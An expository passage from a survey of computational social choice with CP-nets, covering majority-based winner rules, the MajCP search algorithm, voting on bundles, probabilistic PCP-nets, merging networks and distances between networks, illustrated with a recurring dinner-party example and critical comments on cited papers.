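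- The Schwartz set contains every outcome from which no chain leads to a point of no return. If a chain leads from x to y, another must lead back.
- The Smith set is the smallest set in which every member is reachable from every outcome outside the set, with no chain leading out.
- The Copeland rule gives an outcome one point for each outcome that has a chain to it but none back, and subtracts one point for each outcome to which it has a chain but none back. The highest score wins.

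For the dinner, all three rules select mr and fw, so the host needs a way to break the tie. For the neighbours, all three produce a tie between building everything and building nothing. This seems a serious fault, since any sensible tie-breaking method would have to use the comparisons that the procedure was designed to avoid. The example also shows that the method, unlike sequential voting, lacks consistency, because each neighbour alone would choose to build everything but together they may not.

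The method does correct the worst failure of rank voting. In the earlier example with three features, rank voting chose 111, although all three agents preferred 000. Under this method, 0 wins every swap vote, whatever the values of the other features, so 000 is the global winner.

The 2008 paper states that all three rules always select every local winner. *Computational Voting Theory* (Xia, 2011) omits the Copeland rule from this claim. Under Copeland, a local winner with few chains leading to it can score lower than another local winner and so not be selected.

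### None, one or a thousand

If the agents' CP-nets are random, there is on average exactly one local winner, however many features there are. Conitzer, Lang and Xia (2011), in *Hypercubewise Preference Aggregation in Multi-Issue Domains*, assume that all CP-nets, including cyclic ones, are equally likely. With an odd number of agents, each swap vote is then like the toss of a fair coin. An outcome must win n votes, one for each feature, to be a local winner, so each of the 2^n outcomes has a 1/2^n probability of being one.

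Although groups have one local winner on average, many have none. Conitzer and colleagues proved that the probability of at least one local winner never falls below 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent. Their simulations, with up to 15 features, were consistent with this bound.

Some groups have many local winners, though never more than half of all outcomes, because two outcomes that differ by one swap can't both be local winners. If Alice, Bob and Carol plan ten dinners together and their preferences for each evening don't depend on the other evenings, each evening can be either mr or fw, which gives 1,024 local winners among about a million plans.

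Checking whether a given outcome is a local winner takes only one vote per feature, but Li and colleagues report that finding the local winners is NP-complete. The two cyclic diners help explain why it is hard even to tell whether one exists. Suppose we want to know whether a logical formula is satisfiable. We represent each variable by a pair of features on which the majorities behave like the matching diner. This pair has two stable states, which stand for true and false. We represent each clause by another pair. When the clause is true, the majority wants the first feature to be 1 and the second to match it, which is stable. When the clause is false, the majority wants the first feature to differ from the second and the second to match the first, so the pair is never stable. A local winner therefore exists exactly when some assignment makes every clause true.

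Three agents with acyclic networks can produce all these majorities. As with the dinner, one agent has a conditional table for the first half of each pair and another has one for the second half. On every feature, the other two agents have opposite unconditional preferences, so they cancel out. A clause with three entries needs at most four parents, so the tables stay small.

Applying the Schwartz rule is harder still, because it involves chains of arrows. Xia and colleagues note that testing whether an outcome is in the Schwartz set is PSPACE-complete. They reduce the work by dividing the features into blocks so that no agent's preferences in one block depend on a later block. If the guests' dessert preferences depend on the wine, the first block is Main and Wine, with winners mr and fw. The group then votes on dessert once for each of these winners. If majorities want cheese after red wine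 and fruit after white, the overall winners are mr with cheese and fw with fruit. The method takes time polynomial in the number of winners and the number of outcomes in the largest block, so it helps only if both are small.

### Using local winners to narrow the search

Local winners are still useful for finding majority-optimal outcomes, even if they are unreliable as final choices. A majority-optimal outcome loses no pairwise vote, including swap votes, so a search can ignore every outcome that loses a swap vote. Li and colleagues' algorithm, MajCP, finds the remaining candidates with a SAT solver and then compares each with all other outcomes.

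The solver receives one condition per feature, which describes when a majority wants each value. For Main, Alice always votes for meat, Bob does only when the wine is red, and Carol never does, so the majority condition is "meat if and only if red". The condition for Wine is "red if and only if meat". Only mr and fw satisfy both conditions, and the second step confirms that these two outcomes are majority optimal.

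With an even number of agents, a vote on a swap can end in a tie, and then the condition allows both values. In an example by Li and colleagues with four agents and four features, the conditions narrow 16 outcomes down to one. A majority always wants the fourth feature to be 0. Given that, the first feature has to be 1, then the second has to be 0, and finally the third. The remaining outcome also passes the second step.

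Translating the tables into conditions takes polynomial time if the number of parents is bounded. Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on groups of 5 and 15 agents with two to ten binary features and up to six parents per feature. They ran 5,000 random cases for each combination. At ten features, MajCP was more than a thousand times faster than comparing all 523,776 pairs of outcomes directly.

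They also ran 100 cases with eleven features for each group size. With 5 agents, the direct method took more than 5,000 seconds on average and MajCP took about 10. With 15 agents, the direct method averaged more than 9,000 seconds and MajCP about 15.

The second step takes most of the remaining time. For 15 agents and ten features, MajCP needed less than 0.04 seconds when there were no candidates to check. Each candidate must be compared with 1,023 other outcomes, and each comparison can require searching for chains in every agent's network. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect similar speed with twenty features, where each candidate must be compared with more than a million other outcomes.

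Sometimes the search finds no candidates at all, which proves that no majority-optimal outcome exists. Li and colleagues recorded how often this happened:

| Agents | 2 features | 4 features | 6 features | 8 features | 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.7% | 12.7% | 19.7% | 22.1% | 24.5% |
| 15 | 5.4% | 16.0% | 22.2% | 25.4% | 27.9% |

These shares are lower than the uniform model predicts. With two features, four fair coin tosses produce a cycle 12.5 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent in the table. The networks must have come from some other distribution, but Li and colleagues do not say how they generated them, so it is unclear what the percentages imply for other groups.

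An earlier paper by the same researchers, *An Efficient Procedure for Collective Decision-making with CP-nets* (Li, Vo and Kowalczyk, 2010), proposes a procedure that guarantees a Pareto-optimal outcome without requiring a shared structure. This guarantee is weak, since any agent's favourite outcome is Pareto optimal. More usefully, the procedure's results in experiments came close to the minimax solution, which makes the worst-off agent as well off as possible.

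### Voting on bundles

Neither swap votes nor MajCP can choose between mr and fw. The guests could decide by voting on main dish and wine as a bundle. In *Aggregating Dependency Graphs into Voting Agendas in Multi-Issue Elections*, Airiau, Endriss and colleagues (2011) study how to choose an agenda, meaning the bundles and the order in which to vote on them. The organiser only needs to know the agents' arrows in advance, not their tables.

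The safest agenda uses the clusters described earlier for sequential voting, putting features whose arrows form a cycle in the combined graph into one bundle. No agent has to guess, and the largest bundle is as small as it can be under that condition.

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol vote on the four dinners with the Borda rule, which now gives 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second and 1 for a third. Alice and Bob together give 4 points each to mr, fw and mw, and none to fr. Carol gives 3 points to fr and none to mw. Her network does not determine whether she prefers mr or fw, but the Borda rule requires her to rank them. Whichever she ranks second wins with 6 points, and the other gets 5.

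Bundling also solves the three neighbours' problem. Their arrows form a cycle from pool to library to car park and back to pool, so they vote on all eight combinations at once. Each of them ranks building everything first, so any reasonable rule will select it.

The drawback is that agents have to compare all the combinations in a bundle. In their chapter of the *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* (2016), Lang and Xia consider ranking all combinations practical for up to four or five binary features (16 or 32 combinations).

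Voting on small bundles of features accommodates only a slightly larger share of groups. With ten features, an agenda of ten separate votes fits 2^45 of the 2^90 possible sets of arrows. An agenda of five votes on pairs fits 2^50, which is 32 times as many but still a tiny share.

Airiau and colleagues therefore also consider ignoring some arrows. The organiser sets a quota and keeps an arrow only if at least that many agents have it. A higher quota breaks up the bundles, but more agents have to guess. They tested each quota on 1,000 simulated groups of ten agents, with ten features. Each agent's arrows were a random variation on a common set. With a quota of one, all ten features formed a single bundle. With a quota of four, the largest bundle had 4.57 features on average, which they consider a good balance.

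That recommendation depends heavily on how they produced the variation. The common set had five arrows. Each agent kept each of them with 80 percent probability and gained each of the 85 missing arrows with 20 percent probability, so about 17 of an agent's 21 arrows were noise. Ten agents together had around 81 of the 90 possible arrows, which made one huge bundle almost inevitable. If real agents' dependencies have common causes, such as wine going with food, safe agendas might have much smaller bundles.

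A quota can also discard useful information. In another of their examples, one agent has an arrow from a to b, a second from b to c, and a third from a to c. No arrow has majority support, so a majority quota permits any order of the votes. If the organiser picks c, b, a, all three agents have to guess, although none would have to with the order a, b, c. Keeping every arrow that doesn't complete a cycle would avoid this mistake.

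### Asking for different information

Other methods change what the agents submit. *On the Complexity of Winner Determination and Strategic Control in Conditional Approval Voting* (Markakis and Papasotiropoulos, 2022) studies ballots on which voters approve values of a feature depending on the values of other features. The conditional minisum rule selects the outcome with the fewest disapprovals. If the guests approve the top value in each row of their tables, mr and fw receive two disapprovals each, while mw and fr receive four each. The rule always selects at least one outcome, even when majorities form a cycle. It also works well for the neighbours, since building everything receives no disapprovals and building nothing receives three. Finding the winner is hard in general but tractable in some special cases.

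Agents could also state which features matter most to them. Lang, Mengin and Xia, in *Aggregating Conditionally Lexicographic Preferences on Multi-Issue Domains*, assume that each agent compares two outcomes by the most important feature on which the outcomes differ. Both the order of importance and the preferred values may depend on the values of more important features. The agents don't need to share an order of importance. For some voting rules, finding the winner is a weighted MaxSAT problem, where the goal is to find the outcome that satisfies the greatest total weight of conditions.

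Alice's and Bob's rankings already have this form, with the main dish most important to Alice and the wine most important to Bob. Carol would only have to say which of the two matters more to her. If it is the main dish, she prefers fw to mr, and fw beats every other dinner by 2 to 1. If it is the wine, she prefers mr to fw, and mr beats every other dinner by 2 to 1.

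## Can the agents' networks be merged into one?

A vote gives the host a dinner, or at least a short list, but the caterer from the introduction wants one network for the whole group that she can reuse whenever her supplies change. She could also use it to compare two menus without asking anyone. Cornelio, Goldsmith and colleagues (2021), in *Reasoning with PCP-Nets*, add that one network is easier to store and send than the hundreds or thousands that a large system might collect.

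For Alice, Carol and Dan, a majority vote on every table row produces such a network. They prefer fish to meat, red to white with meat, and white to red with fish, each by 2 to 1. The resulting network combines Carol's table for Main with Alice's table for Wine, so it matches no agent's own network. Alice, Bob and Carol also have a majority network, based on the swap votes that Conitzer and colleagues studied, but it is cyclic and the sweep does not work on it.

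The majority network does not record the size of each majority, so a 2 to 1 vote looks the same as a unanimous one. It can also need enormous tables when there are many agents.

### Recording the size of each majority

A probabilistic CP-net, or PCP-net, has a probability for each possible order of the values in each row, instead of a single order. If we pick one order in every row according to these probabilities, we get an ordinary CP-net, so a PCP-net defines a probability distribution over CP-nets. The picks in different rows are independent, so the probability of a CP-net is the product of the probabilities of the orders in its rows.

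*Reasoning with PCP-nets in a Multi-Agent Context* (Cornelio, Grandi and colleagues, 2015) builds a PCP-net from an O-legal profile with binary features. Its proportion method includes every arrow that appears in any agent's network. In each row, the probability of an order is the share of agents who have that order.

| Row | Alice | Carol | Dan | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | m | f | f | meat first 1/3, fish first 2/3 |
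| Wine, with meat | r | r | w | red first 2/3, white first 1/3 |
| Wine, with fish | w | r | w | red first 1/3, white first 2/3 |

Three rows with two possible orders each give eight networks. The most probable is the majority network, with a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 8/27, or about 30 percent. Each guest's network has a probability of 4/27, so the three together account for only 44 percent, and the rest is spread over networks that no guest has.

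Cornelio and colleagues also tried a least-squares method. It sets the probabilities to minimize the sum of the squared differences between each submitted network's probability and its actual frequency. An example from the 2021 paper can be recast as a dinner for ten. Five guests want fish, and prefer white wine with meat but red with fish. Four have Dan's network and one has Alice's. Alice's network therefore has a frequency of 10 percent, but its probability is 0.5 percent under the proportion method and only about 0.1 percent under least squares.

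Both methods can take exponential time, because a feature may have many parents when all the agents' arrows are combined in one graph. The proportion method is fast if each feature has few possible parents across the group.

### Two ways to choose a dinner

To choose a best dinner from a PCP-net, the caterer can find either the optimal dinner in the most probable network or the dinner most likely to be optimal in a network drawn at random.

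For Alice, Carol and Dan, the majority network's optimum is fw, which also has the highest chance of being optimal, 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

The answers can differ in other groups. Suppose three of five guests prefer fish to meat. All five want red wine with meat, but with fish three want white and two want red. The most probable network has fw as its optimum. But the probability that fw is optimal is only 3/5 × 3/5 = 36 percent, compared with 2/5 × 1 = 40 percent for mr, because the 60 percent probability of fish is split between two wines.

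Finding the most probable network only requires choosing the more probable order in each row. Finding the most probable optimal outcome is harder, because going through the features from parents to children can miss it, as it would miss mr here. If the graph is a tree, the computer can work from the bottom up in linear time, in this example by finding the best wine for each main dish and then comparing the resulting pairs. For general graphs, Cornelio and colleagues translate the task into a search for the most probable state of a Bayesian network, a standard model of dependent random events. That search is NP-hard in general but fast when the graph is close to a tree.

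The optimum of the most probable network is always the sequential majority winner, because the likelier order in each row is the one most agents have, and the forward sweep goes through the rows in the same sequence as the vote. The proportion method thus extends sequential voting, since it selects the same dinner when everything is available and also lets the caterer reuse the network if an item is unavailable.

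Cornelio and colleagues prove that this rule satisfies participation and never selects an outcome if there is another that every agent prefers. Lang and Xia's counterexamples are consistent with this result because they rely on comparisons that the agents' CP-nets do not determine.

To compare the methods, Cornelio and colleagues generated random O-legal profiles, 100 for each setting. One series had 20 agents and up to ten features, with at most two parents per feature. Another had up to 30 agents and three features, with at most one parent per feature. They tested each way of setting the probabilities with each way of choosing an outcome, along with plurality voting, which selects the outcome that is the favourite of the most agents. One method beat another on a profile if its outcome won under the max rule.

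The proportion method with the most probable network did best. The proportion method also beat least squares whichever way the outcome was chosen, and the number of agents made little difference. This is some evidence for the method, but the methods were compared by counting majorities, which favours a method that follows the majority in every row. Cornelio and colleagues attribute the result to the method's "majoritarian" nature. They also suggest that the most probable network belongs to the most representative agent, but this need not be true, since the most probable network for Alice, Carol and Dan belongs to none of them.

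### What the merged network forgets

The proportions for Alice, Carol and Dan are correct in every row, yet the PCP-net misrepresents their favourites.

| Dinner | Share of guests with this favourite | Chance of being optimal in the PCP-net |
|---|---|---|
| fw | 1/3 (Dan) | 4/9 |
| mr | 1/3 (Alice) | 2/9 |
| fr | 1/3 (Carol) | 2/9 |
| mw | 0 | 1/9 |

Meat with white wine is nobody's favourite, but it gets a chance of 1/9 because the PCP-net combines Alice's preference for meat with Dan's for white wine. The proportion method records how many agents have each order, but not which orders occur together in one agent's tables.

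The error is larger when the group consists of two camps. Suppose half the guests always prefer meat and red wine, and the other half always prefer fish and white wine. Every probability is then 1/2, and each of the four dinners has a 1/4 chance of being optimal, although two of them are nobody's favourite. No other choice of probabilities would fix this. If p is the probability of meat and q is the probability of red wine, both pq and (1 − p)(1 − q) would have to be 1/2. Subtracting the equations gives p + q = 1, so pq can be at most 1/4.

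Cornelio and colleagues acknowledge that independence is often unrealistic, since people who prefer fish to meat may also tend to prefer wine to beer. They still consider the assumption reasonable when the data come from several people. That argument seems to confuse independence between people with independence between one person's preferences. Alice's tables may well be independent of Dan's, but the method requires her preference about the main dish to be independent of her own preferences about the wine.

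The same problem affects a statistic that they recommend for market surveys, the probability of an arrow. This is the chance that a randomly drawn network has a real dependency between two features, and they read it as how far the agents agree on that dependency. In the dinner example, the wine preference is the same for both main dishes with probability 2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so the arrow from Main to Wine has a probability of 5/9, although only one guest in three has it. Carol always wants red and Dan always wants white, but a network that takes one row from each of them has the arrow.

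### Comparing two outcomes in a PCP-net

In a PCP-net, the answer to a dominance query is the total probability of the networks in which one outcome dominates the other. For fw to dominate mr, the network must rank fish above meat, which has probability 2/3. A chain from mr to fw then exists unless the network ranks red first with both main dishes, which has probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. The probability that fw dominates mr is therefore 2/3 × 7/9 = 14/27, or 52 percent. The probability that mr dominates fw is 7/27, or 26 percent. Dominance by fw is thus twice as likely in the PCP-net, whereas the real guests are evenly split, since Dan prefers fw, Alice prefers mr and Carol's preference is unknown.

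Exact answers are #P-hard to compute, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem. Cornelio and colleagues therefore derive lower and upper bounds for binary PCP-nets whose graph is a polytree, which has no loops even if we ignore the direction of the arrows.

To find the lower bound for x over y, we look at each feature on which the two outcomes differ. Its parents may take several combinations of values on the way from y to x, and each combination has its own row. We compute the probability that at least one of these rows favours the value in x, and multiply the results for all the differing features:

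P(x dominates y) ≥ ∏ᵢ (1 − ∏ᵤ P(row u for feature i favours y's value))

The bound leaves out some detours, in which a feature changes and later changes back so that another feature can improve. The dinner example has no detours, so the bound of 2/3 × 7/9 is exact.

The upper bound uses only the differing features whose ancestors all have the same values in x and y. Such a feature has to improve in one particular row, so the answer can't be higher than the probability of that row's order. For fw over mr, only Main qualifies, so the bound is 2/3. The caterer would learn that the probability is between 52 and 67 percent.

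In experiments with up to 30 features, the average gap between the bounds was 0.1 to 0.2. With up to seven features, Cornelio and colleagues could also compute the exact probability, and the lower bound was on average within 0.006 of it. They give no average running times because some cases took seconds and others days.

These bounds may no longer apply once the agents' networks are merged. Suppose one agent has an arrow from A to B, another from B to C and a third from A to C. Each network is a polytree and the profile is O-legal, but the combined graph is not a polytree because it contains a loop if we ignore the arrows' directions.

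Cornelio and colleagues tested how well the PCP-net represents the agents. For random pairs of outcomes, they compared the share of agents who prefer one outcome to the other with the probability of that preference in the PCP-net. The average difference rose from 0.023 with two features to 0.047 with six, and they conclude that the method is accurate.

These figures probably make the method look better than it would for real groups. The researchers filled in each row of the agents' tables independently at random, so the profiles had almost none of the correlation that merging destroys. For Alice, Carol and Dan, the difference for fw over mr is 14/27 − 1/3, or about 0.19. The figure 0.047 is also not clearly small, because two random outcomes of six binary features differ in three features on average, and a random network without arrows ranks such a pair in a given direction only one time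 in eight.

Cornelio and colleagues also report that yes-or-no answers from the most probable network matched the agents' answers more than 90 percent of the time. The agents' answer counted as "yes" only if more than half of them preferred the first outcome. Such majorities are rare for random networks, so a program that always answered "no" might have done well too.

### The network with the least disagreement

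If the caterer wants an ordinary CP-net, she needs a standard for how well it represents the group. One of several ways to measure the distance between two networks is to count the swaps they order differently. In *Approximation Algorithms for Preference Aggregation Using CP-Nets*, Ali, Yang and Zilles (2024) use this measure and look for the network with the smallest total distance over all agents. Counting only swaps avoids incomparability and long searches for chains.

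For Alice, Carol and Dan, the majority network differs from one guest's preference on each of the four swaps, for a total of 4 disagreements. The total would be 5 for Carol's or Dan's network and 6 for Alice's. No network can have a lower total than the majority network, which matches the larger group's preference on every swap. The majority network is also the most probable network under the proportion method when the profile is O-legal, the features are binary and there are no ties.

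Swaps of one feature depend only on that feature's table, so the caterer can merge the tables one feature at a time, but the result may be too large to write down. Suppose 21 guests are choosing between red and white wine, and each guest's preference depends on a different one of 21 other binary features, such as the starter, the main dish or the music. Each guest's table has two rows, so together they have 42. But any of the 21 features can change the majority, so the group's table needs all of them as parents and has 2^21 rows, more than two million. Ali and colleagues use a family of examples like this one to show that no method can always produce the best network in polynomial time, since even writing it down can take exponential time.

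This difficulty comes partly from the format. If the caterer keeps the original 42 rows, she can find the majority for any particular meal by counting 21 votes. She needs the huge table only if she must have a real CP-net, for example to use software written for single agents.

Ali and colleagues trace the problem to the number of agents. Adding features doesn't cause it by itself, but each additional agent can introduce new parents. They say the best table can be computed in linear time when the number of agents is fixed, but their argument seems to support only a polynomial bound. If three agents each have ten parents and share none of them, the input has 3,072 rows, but the merged table can need 2^30, or about a billion. With t agents, the size of the merged table can grow with the t-th power of the size of the largest input table.

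### Settling for a smaller table

A simple way to keep the merged network small is to copy one agent's table for each feature, choosing the table with the least total disagreement. For the dinner, this means copying Carol's table for Main and Alice's for Wine, which happens to give the best possible network.

The total for a copied table is less than twice the optimal total. With t agents, the agent whose table is closest to the optimal one is at a distance of at most 1/t of the optimal total. Her disagreement with any other agent is at most her own distance from the optimal table plus the other agent's distance from it. Summed over the other agents, these disagreements come to at most 2 − 2/t times the optimal total, a factor of 4/3 for three agents and close to 2 for large groups.

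Some groups reach this limit. Suppose the wine can depend on the starter and the main dish, and four guests each want white wine except with one combination, which is different for each guest. The best table for the group is "always white", which differs from one guest's table on each combination, for a total of 4 disagreements. Each guest's own table differs from each of the other three on two combinations, for a total of 6, or 1.5 times as many. With 1,024 guests and ten parents, the same pattern gives a ratio of 1.998.

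The improved algorithm from Ali and colleagues copies only an agent's set of parents and fills in the table again:

1. Take one agent's parents for the feature, and list every combination of their values.
2. For each combination, count how many times the agents favour each value, over all matching swaps.
3. Put the more frequent value first in that row.
4. Repeat this for every agent's set of parents, and keep the table with the least disagreement.

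For the four guests, white wins every row, so the algorithm finds the optimal table. It takes polynomial time because the result never has more rows than the largest input table. It also can't do worse than copying, since refilling an agent's table never increases the total disagreement.

The improved algorithm does not always find the best network. Suppose one guest wants red wine exactly when there is a starter, another exactly when the main dish is meat, and a third exactly when there is dessert. A table that follows the majority in every case has eight rows and a total disagreement of 6. If the algorithm uses only the starter as a parent, the other two guests' votes cancel out in each row. The result is the first guest's table, with a total disagreement of 8, or 4/3 of the majority table's. When they wrote their paper, Ali and colleagues knew of no case in which the improved algorithm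 had a worse ratio.

Whether a fast algorithm can guarantee a ratio of 4/3 for every group is still open. Simple copying, the method mentioned in the introduction, achieves this ratio for trees. *Approximation Ratio for Preference Aggregation Using Tree CP-Nets* (Ali, Ogundare and colleagues, 2025) proves this for all groups in which every feature has at most one parent in each network. Two opposite tables with the same parent cancel out, and removing them can only make the ratio worse, so the proof only needs to cover groups without such pairs. Any two of the remaining tables are either identical or disagree on exactly half the swaps, so the best table to copy is the one that occurs most often.

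A ratio close to 1 does not necessarily mean that a network represents the agents well. In the wine example with 21 guests, copying any guest's two-row table gives only about 16 percent more disagreement than the optimal table, which has two million rows. But "always red", which ignores all the guests' conditions, is within about 21 percent of the optimum. When preferences are this divided, even the best network disagrees with many agents, and a poor one is not much worse by this measure. Copying one guest's table also lets that guest decide the wine for everyone.

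### Treating disagreement as error

The majority network has another justification if the agents are all trying to describe the same thing. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2005) considers elections in which a correct outcome exists and each vote is a noisy perception of it. Given a model of the noise, we can look for the outcome that makes the observed votes most likely.

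For CP-nets, this could mean that there is one correct network and that each agent judges each swap correctly with the same probability p, greater than 1/2. If the errors are independent, the probability of the submitted networks is p^A × (1 − p)^D, where A is the number of agreements with the correct network and D the number of disagreements. A + D is fixed, so the most likely network is the one with the fewest disagreements, which is again the majority network.

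In 2010, Xia, Conitzer and Lang assumed a correct outcome instead of a correct network. In their models for binary features, an agent voting on whether to swap one feature's value tends to favour the value in the correct outcome. The vote's reliability depends on how many of the other features already match that outcome.

The result can depend on this assumption. If votes are informative only when all the other features match, we score each dinner by the votes it receives in its own two swaps. Of six possible votes, fw gets 4, mr and fr get 3 each, and mw gets 2, so fw is the most likely correct dinner. If instead votes on all swaps are equally informative, fish gets 4 of the 6 votes on the main dish, but red and white get 3 each, so fw ties with fr.

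If agents approve the top value in each row, the narrower assumption leads to the same rule as conditional minisum. Xia and his coauthors proved that finding the rule's winner is NP-hard. When votes are equally informative, a computer can find the winner in polynomial time by counting each feature separately.

Assuming that there is a correct answer makes sense when several sources report on one person's preferences. Three waiters may remember a regular guest's tastes differently, or the guest may answer the same questionnaire carelessly on three days. Combining the reports should cancel out some of the mistakes. The assumption fits Alice and Carol much less well, because Carol isn't making a mistake when she prefers fish to meat.

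With large groups, the difference becomes extreme. Suppose 67 of 100 guests prefer fish, and we assume that each guest perceives the correct main dish with probability 0.67. If fish and meat were equally likely to be correct before the vote, the odds for fish after it are (0.67/0.33)^34, or nearly 30 billion to one. A caterer who believed this would serve fish every week. But if the other 33 guests simply like meat, the vote is no evidence that they are mistaken, and she might well serve meat one week in three.

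The profile can provide evidence against the error model. Independent mistakes should be scattered across the tables. If the guests who disagree with the majority on the main dish are mostly those who also disagree with it on the wine, as in the group with two camps, they probably have different tastes.

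## How far apart are two agents' networks, and what lies between them?

Suppose the host wants to seat the two guests with the most similar tastes next to each other. She needs to measure how far apart two guests' networks are, but the most obvious measures are misleading.

### Favourites and table rows

Alice's and Bob's preferences are closer to each other than to Carol's, even though their favourite dinners (mr and fw) have nothing in common. Alice and Bob agree on three of the six pairs of dinners, because both put fr last. Carol agrees with each of them on only one pair and disagrees on four, although her favourite (fr) has the same wine as Alice's and the same main dish as Bob's. A host who compared only favourites would therefore think Alice and Bob were the worst match.

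Counting the table rows that differ doesn't work well either, because a row near the top of the graph affects more comparisons. If Alice reversed her single row for Main, her order would change from mr ≻ mw ≻ fw ≻ fr to fw ≻ fr ≻ mr ≻ mw, which reverses four pairs. Reversing both of her rows for Wine would reverse only two pairs.

*Interest-Matching Comparisons using CP-nets* (Wicker, 2006), a master's thesis on matching people in online social networks, gives an example with three binary features in a chain, A → B → C. Wicker reversed one preference table at a time and measured the distance from the original network. A pair of outcomes counts as one half if only one of the two networks orders it.

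| Reversed table | Rows changed | Swaps reversed | Distance, out of 28 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 15 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Each change reverses four swaps, so the swap count that Ali and colleagues used for merging networks is the same for all three. They differ only on pairs of outcomes more than one flip apart.

### Counting pairs of outcomes

Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018), in *On the Distance Between CP-nets*, adapt the Kendall tau distance, which counts the pairs that two complete rankings order differently. For two networks A and B, the distance is:

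d(A, B) = reversed + p × one-sided

Here "reversed" is the number of pairs of outcomes that the networks order in opposite ways, and "one-sided" is the number of pairs that only one of them orders. Pairs that both networks order the same way, or that both leave incomparable, add nothing. The penalty p is at least 1/2 and less than 1. To compare distances between networks of different sizes, we divide each distance by the number of pairs that at least one of the networks orders, which gives a value between 0 and 1.

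With a penalty of 1/2, the guests' distances are:

| Guests | Reversed | One-sided | Distance | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Alice and Carol | 4 | 1 | 4.5 | 0.75 |
| Bob and Carol | 4 | 1 | 4.5 | 0.75 |

Alice and Bob are the closest pair, although their favourites differ in both features. Carol's distances include half points because her tables don't rank fw against mr. She would be at 5 from Alice and 4 from Bob if she preferred fw, and at 4 from Alice and 5 from Bob if she preferred mr, so her average distance from each is 4.5.

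The distance is a metric. It is symmetric, it is zero only for identical networks (provided they have no redundant arrows), and it satisfies the triangle inequality, so going through a third network is never shorter than going directly.

The lower limit on p is needed to satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose one guest's order is fr ≻ fw ≻ mw ≻ mr and another's is fr ≻ mr ≻ mw ≻ fw. Each reverses one of Carol's pairs and orders the pair she leaves open, so each is at distance 1 + p from her, while the distance between the two guests is 3. Their distances to Carol add up to 2 + 2p, which is less than 3 if p is below 1/2, violating the inequality.

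A theorem by Bogart, which Wicker relied on, also supports choosing exactly 1/2. Bogart listed seven axioms for distances between incomplete orders and proved that only one distance satisfies them all. That distance gives a one-sided pair half the weight of a reversed one.

### What the count ignores

The count gives every pair the same weight, including pairs of dinners that nobody would choose. Alice and Bob's three agreements all involve fr, fish with red wine. If the kitchen can't serve that dinner, only three pairs remain, and Alice and Bob disagree on all of them. Carol is now 1.5 from each of them, so Alice and Bob, who were the closest two guests, are now the furthest apart. *Distances Between Partial Preference Orderings* (2024) argues more generally that most measures of this kind ignore how relevant the items are and where they rank. For a seating plan, the host should probably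 count only pairs of dinners she might serve.

In *Constrained CP-nets Similarity*, Alkhiri and Mouhoub propose a measure for agents who face such bans. It counts the swaps that two networks order the same way. Both agents must have the same arrows and the same constraints, so the measure can't be used to compare Alice with Bob. It also counts swaps that involve forbidden outcomes, so the bans don't affect the result.

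Another problem arises when one agent has no preferences about a feature. Wicker handles this by copying the smaller network's order for each value of the missing feature and treating outcomes in different copies as incomparable. In the chain A → B → C, an agent who has the same tables for A and B but ignores C is then 7.5 pairs away from the original, while an agent with the opposite table for C is only 5 pairs away. It seems odd that an agent who doesn't care about the last feature is further away than one who wants the opposite.

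### Computing the distance

The direct method compares every pair of outcomes. Nine binary features give 130,816 pairs, and Loreggia and colleagues needed about 33 seconds to compare two networks of that size. They conjecture that no fast exact method exists. They also offer a proof that even checking whether the distance is zero is hard, but that result can't be right for the networks they consider, which are acyclic and have no redundant arrows. Two such networks are at distance zero only if their tables are identical, which a computer can check quickly.

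Their first approximation, O-CPD, requires an order of the features that suits both agents. It works as follows:

1. Give each feature the same parents in both networks, repeating rows where necessary.
2. Find the rows that differ.
3. For each of these rows, add 2^(n − 1 − k + l), where n is the number of features, k is the number of parents, and l is the number of features that come later in the order.
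4. Divide the sum by the total number of pairs, 2^(n−1) × (2^n − 1).

This amounts to completing each agent's order by treating earlier features as more important, then counting the pairs of outcomes that the two agents order differently. A row determines the order of two outcomes when both match its condition, agree on all earlier features and differ on the row's own feature. Later features can take any values in either outcome, so a row with more features after it orders more pairs and counts for more.

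For Alice and Carol, the row for Main adds 4 and the row for wine with fish adds 1. The result is 5/6, or 0.83, compared with an exact distance of 0.75. For the three changes in Wicker's chain, the method gives 16, 8 and 4 pairs instead of 15, 9 and 5.

The approximation is much worse for networks with few arrows. Suppose two guests have networks with ten binary features and no arrows, and they disagree on one feature. The exact scaled distance is about 0.25, whichever feature it is. O-CPD gives 0.5 if that feature comes first in the order and 0.001 if it comes last, even though any order is consistent with both networks.

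The second approximation, I-CPD, needs no common order, so it also works for Alice and Bob. It weights each differing row by the number of swaps the row determines, and doubles that weight once for each child of the row's feature. It ignores more distant descendants, so in Wicker's chain it gives the same weight to reversing A as to reversing B.

Loreggia and colleagues tested O-CPD and I-CPD on random networks with two to nine binary features, using 1,000 networks of each size. Each test asked which of two networks was closer to a third. When the networks shared a suitable order, O-CPD gave the wrong answer about 9 percent of the time and I-CPD about 13 percent, with little change as the number of features grew. For nine features, both took 27 milliseconds.

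They also report that the average error never exceeds 10 percent, but this figure is less informative because they averaged signed errors, so overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Their theoretical bound doesn't help much either. It relies on O-CPD being able to go wrong only on pairs that at least one network leaves incomparable, but a network with ten features and no arrows leaves 89 percent of pairs incomparable.

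O-CPD also gives a reason to use sequential majority voting on binary features. Suppose we change the agents' tables as little as possible, measured by O-CPD, until everyone has the same network. Loreggia and colleagues show that the result is the majority network, whose optimum is the sequential winner.

They claim that the same holds if the agents only need to end up with the same favourite, but this seems false. Suppose six of eleven guests prefer fish to meat. With fish, six want white wine and five want red, and with meat everyone wants red. The sequential winner is fw. Making it everyone's favourite means reversing the Main row for five guests, at four pairs each, and the fish row for five guests, at one pair each, for a total of 25 pairs. Making mr everyone's favourite only requires reversing the Main row for six guests, which is 24 pairs.

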